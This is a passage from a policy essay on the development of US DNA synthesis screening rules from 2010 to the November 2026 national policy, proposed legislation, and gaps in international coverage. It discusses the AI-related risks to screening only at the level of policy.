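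Compliance remained voluntary. Gronvall had told KBIA that researchers with federal funding should have to buy from suppliers that follow the guidelines, because screening would then become a commercial advantage instead of a burden. The October 2023 executive order on AI adopted this idea. The same order set the compute threshold for biological models, so concern about AI strengthened a standard that predated that concern by more than a decade.

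### A funding condition and its withdrawal

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its screening framework on 29 April 2024. Recipients of federal money for life sciences research were to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from companies that followed it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies* lists those companies' duties, which included screening customers, reporting worrying orders, keeping records and protecting their data. However, companies only had to issue a statement that they complied, and nobody had to test their software.

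The framework was designed to tighten over time. Suppliers could start by screening stretches of 200 nucleotides and would move to 50 in October 2026, because scientists had become better at joining short pieces of DNA into long ones. Screening shorter stretches catches pieces that would otherwise be missed, but it produces more false alarms because a short stretch is less likely to distinguish a dangerous organism from its relatives. The delay gave software makers more than two years to reduce these false alarms.

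Some buyers went further than they had to. Texas A&M University's *Ordering DNA Synthesis Products* (2025) applied the rule to all the university's life sciences research, regardless of who funded it, including research it supported abroad. A single rule is easier to administer than a separate one for each grant, so a funding condition can also affect some research that the funder doesn't pay for.

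The first duties took effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later President Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that told agencies to revise or replace the framework. The official notice on ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* said an update would follow once the new version was available. The replacement missed its deadline by 15 months, and Epstein and colleagues call the path forward in the meantime "uncertain".

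ARI, a US advocacy group, warned in its July 2025 *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* that "policy whiplash between administrations" could weaken suppliers' incentive to invest in screening. A company that spends $200,000 on new software to keep its federally funded customers loses much of that investment if the next president drops the requirement. ARI wanted Congress to protect the funding requirement from a change of administration by putting it into law. Because the technical details age quickly, the law would also include a procedure for agencies to update them without another law.

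A formal international standard, ISO 20688-2, also came out in 2024. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* lists it under a title about producing synthetic genes and controlling their quality, which suggests that it mainly concerns manufacturing quality. ISO published it 14 years after the first US guidance and even longer after the first industry software. This order fits Roberts and Ziosi's advice to leave formal bodies the problems that others already understand. The ISO standard is also voluntary. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends aligning US policy with ISO standards, which would make it easier for a foreign supplier to satisfy both American buyers and its own government.

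### From resemblance to function

All the early rules relied on resemblance, which works when a threat looks like something already in a database. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA synthesis company, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that AI helps scientists design sequences less obviously related to anything in nature, so a design might keep a dangerous function while no longer resembling a known pathogen. A Microsoft-led study in *Science* in October 2025 found gaps of this kind in screening software, and the software's makers then partly repaired them. But Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes that nobody showed the designs would be dangerous.

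The alternative is to flag sequences for what they do, and the 2024 framework planned this change as well. According to guidance from Rutgers University, from 13 October 2026 the definition of a sequence of concern would include any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if it did not come from a regulated organism. This addressed the objection that scientists had made in 2010.

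A standard based on function is much harder to apply than a list of organisms. Two suppliers with the same list and software should flag the same orders. But suppose a customer orders a gene that helps a harmless gut bacterium attach to human cells, and a similar gene helps a related pathogen cause disease. One supplier might decide that the gene is "known to contribute" to disease and investigate, while another might treat it as ordinary biology. Without a common list or method, both can claim to follow the rule, even if the cautious supplier delays harmless research and the relaxed one fills orders it should have investigated.

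The government had promised guidance to settle such questions, but on 2 October 2026, 11 days before the change, the lawyer Ram (2026) wrote in Law360 that it still had not appeared. Suppliers had planned around the date. Eurofins Genomics, for instance, had told customers in its *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance* that checks on oligos, short pieces of DNA, would become stricter that month.

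Besides lacking guidance, suppliers faced a duty under a framework that the government had already said it would revise or replace. A supplier that bought new software might find that the replacement required something else, while one that waited might lose its federally funded customers. The European Union faced a similar problem when the standards for its AI Act were late, and its legislators postponed the duties. The United States did not postpone its date, which fell exactly 16 years after HHS had published its first guidance, and the replacement followed 23 days later.

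A planned date for tightening a standard is therefore not enough on its own. The 2024 framework set a date for widening the definition, but that date was useful to suppliers only if someone had produced a workable method by then.

### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued the *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, known as NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the policy's main terms. Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and anyone they pass the money on to, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The policy takes effect in phases and will be fully in force in October 2027.

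To qualify, a supplier must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The screeners will send their own reports to federal authorities such as the FBI, so a supplier cannot conceal a flagged order to avoid trouble with a good customer.

The biggest change from 2024 is that suppliers' work will be checked, so their own statements will no longer be enough. NIST will write the standards for screening and verification, and will test both screeners and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. These tests will also provide evidence of how often screening fails, which the earlier rules never did.

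NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. Suppliers will no longer have to decide what a vague definition covers, which was the main difficulty in October. The list can also change as biology does, while the duty to screen stays the same. But a dangerous sequence missing from the list could get past every certified supplier.

The policy is also stricter about benchtop synthesizers. The 2024 framework covered their sale. Under the new policy, a machine may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, and it may work offline only to a limited extent and under conditions that NIST has verified.

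The penalties resemble those of the July policy on high-risk research. They include liability under the False Claims Act and up to five years without federal funding, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. But this duty is much easier to understand, because a scientist who buys from a certified supplier does not have to predict what an experiment might produce. Suppliers and NIST make the judgments about screening, in which they have more expertise than a typical laboratory.

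NTI supports the policy but identifies several limits. The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Agencies are supposed to implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but it gives them no means of doing so. A supplier with both federal and private customers may screen everyone for convenience, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A future president can also revise the policy, as happened in 2025. The policy allows up to four years between reviews, and NIST has to carry out its duties only if it has the funding.

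That last condition could matter more than the review date, because sequence-design software will change many times in the four years between reviews. A slow review of the main text does little harm if NIST has the money to update its list and tests continually. Without that money, suppliers could remain certified under outdated checks.

The review of the policy's ambitions may have to come sooner anyway. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a post for the funder Sentinel Bio published the day after the policy's release, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) welcomed the policy as a big step. But they warned that screening only gene-length orders is insufficient because newer methods can assemble genomes from short pieces, and that AI agents may have made many current screening protocols inadequate. They are working on better algorithms and on checks for ever shorter fragments,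 and accept that screening could one day become less robust than they had hoped. This admission carries some weight because Sentinel Bio has championed screening for years.

### Closing the gap for private buyers

Meeting Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030 would still leave a serious gap. The organization wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If 80% screened and 90% of those caught a particular dangerous order, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would fail 72% of the time, but one who knew which suppliers did not screen would succeed at the first attempt.

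For this reason, Joshua and colleagues also want policies to preserve some uncertainty about which suppliers might let an order through. That is hard to combine with certification, because buyers have to know which suppliers are certified, and anyone can then see which are not. Certification works best as a security measure when every supplier must be certified.

Bills in Congress would come closer to this. Reuters' *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (2026) reported in February on S. 3741, a bipartisan bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar. The bill would require suppliers to screen every order and customer. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from AEI, another US think tank, adds that the bill provides for audits and adversarial testing. The bill also includes a regulatory sandbox at NIST. The House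 has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197.

NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants their sponsors to merge them. The table compares the law NTI proposes with the earlier rules.

| | 2010 guidance | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy | Law that NTI proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Nobody | Buyers with federal life sciences funding | The same buyers, who must use certified suppliers | All suppliers, resellers and makers of benchtop machines |
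| Proof that a supplier screens | None required | The supplier's own statement | Verified software and adversarial tests | Verified software, also tested on AI-designed sequences |
| Revision | After 13 years | Replaced after two and a half years | Review at least every four years | Review every two years |

Under NTI's proposal, the Commerce Department would issue binding rules within a year of the law's passage. NTI hopes the law will pass early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

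The proposal has unusually broad support. An open letter of 3 June 2026 called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that researchers, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials signed it. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* lists Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI among the signatories. The letter argued that AI might erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach, and described screening as one of the most effective and least restrictive safeguards available.

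ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* observes that the burden of screening falls mainly on DNA suppliers and costs AI developers little. Signing was therefore easy for the heads of AI companies, and their signatures are weaker evidence than the support of the suppliers, who would pay for the screening. NTI reports that major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole market. Gammack admits that screening is costly, delays some orders and sometimes means turning away revenue, and he complains that a competitor can skip it and win the order.

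The suppliers also have a commercial interest in a mandate. Companies like Gammack's already screen, so it would raise their costs less than those of rivals that don't. Hopkins lists regulatory capture among the risks of turning industry practice into law. NIST could guard against this by verifying free or inexpensive screening software, so that new suppliers could comply without building their own. One open-source screening tool already exists. Tessa Alexanian, who now leads Sentinel Bio's work on DNA security, helped build it.

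California could act before Congress does. Gammack writes that the state is considering a bill, AB 1864, with similar requirements. He credits the state but fears a patchwork of rules that suppliers would find difficult to administer and attackers could easily avoid.

The same applies to countries. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, find that screening has become central to biosecurity policy in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and New Zealand, but many suppliers elsewhere have no explicit duty to screen. ARI noted in January 2026 that a proposed EU biotechnology law included screening and that the United Kingdom was considering a mandate. China has about 34% of the world's suppliers, according to ChinaTalk, which wants the US government to raise screening in its AI talks with China.

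Hopkins thinks access to the American market could spread screening without a treaty. A foreign supplier that wants American customers would have to meet American rules, and might then screen all its orders. This should work for large exporters, but it would do little about a small supplier that sells only at home, or one that profits from customers others have turned away.

### Was the weak standard worth having?

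The early guidance led suppliers to buy software, train people to resolve flags and get used to asking customers what an order was for. Later rules relied on this work. California's public universities keep a dashboard of suppliers that meet the consortium's criteria, and Rutgers strongly recommends buying from the consortium's members. NIST can verify screeners in 2027 because companies have been building and using them for about 20 years. If HHS had waited in 2010 until it knew which other microbes were dangerous, most of this experience would have come later.

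Nobody knows how much screening has improved safety. No biological attack with mail-order DNA is publicly known, but such attacks would be rare even without screening, and anyone deterred by screening leaves no record. The gaps are easier to show. Verified screening will become fully compulsory for federally funded buyers 17 years after the first guidance and 25 years after the poliovirus experiment. The requirement may reach private buyers even later.

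Sunk costs, the most plausible cause of lock-in for safety standards, do not explain the delay. Companies that had invested in the old standard asked for a stricter one, because a binding rule would also apply to competitors that had invested nothing. The NIH could amend its recombinant DNA guidelines every three months because a committee met regularly to do it, but screening had no comparable body. HHS took 13 years to complete one revision, and the next changes depended on which president was in office. *Double-Edged DNA* had predicted that voluntary guidelines would be easier to update than regulations, but that flexibility went largely unused because nobody had the job of updating them.

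A weak standard was also less dangerous here than it would be for open AI models, which nobody can recall after release. When a supplier installs better screening software, it applies to every later order, so an attacker can no longer buy what the old software would have missed. In the earlier decision model, this means *kL* is low.

Benchtop synthesizers are an exception, because a machine shipped without screening may be hard to change. Joshua and colleagues consider securing these machines necessary for their 2030 targets, and as far as they can tell, nobody works on it full-time.
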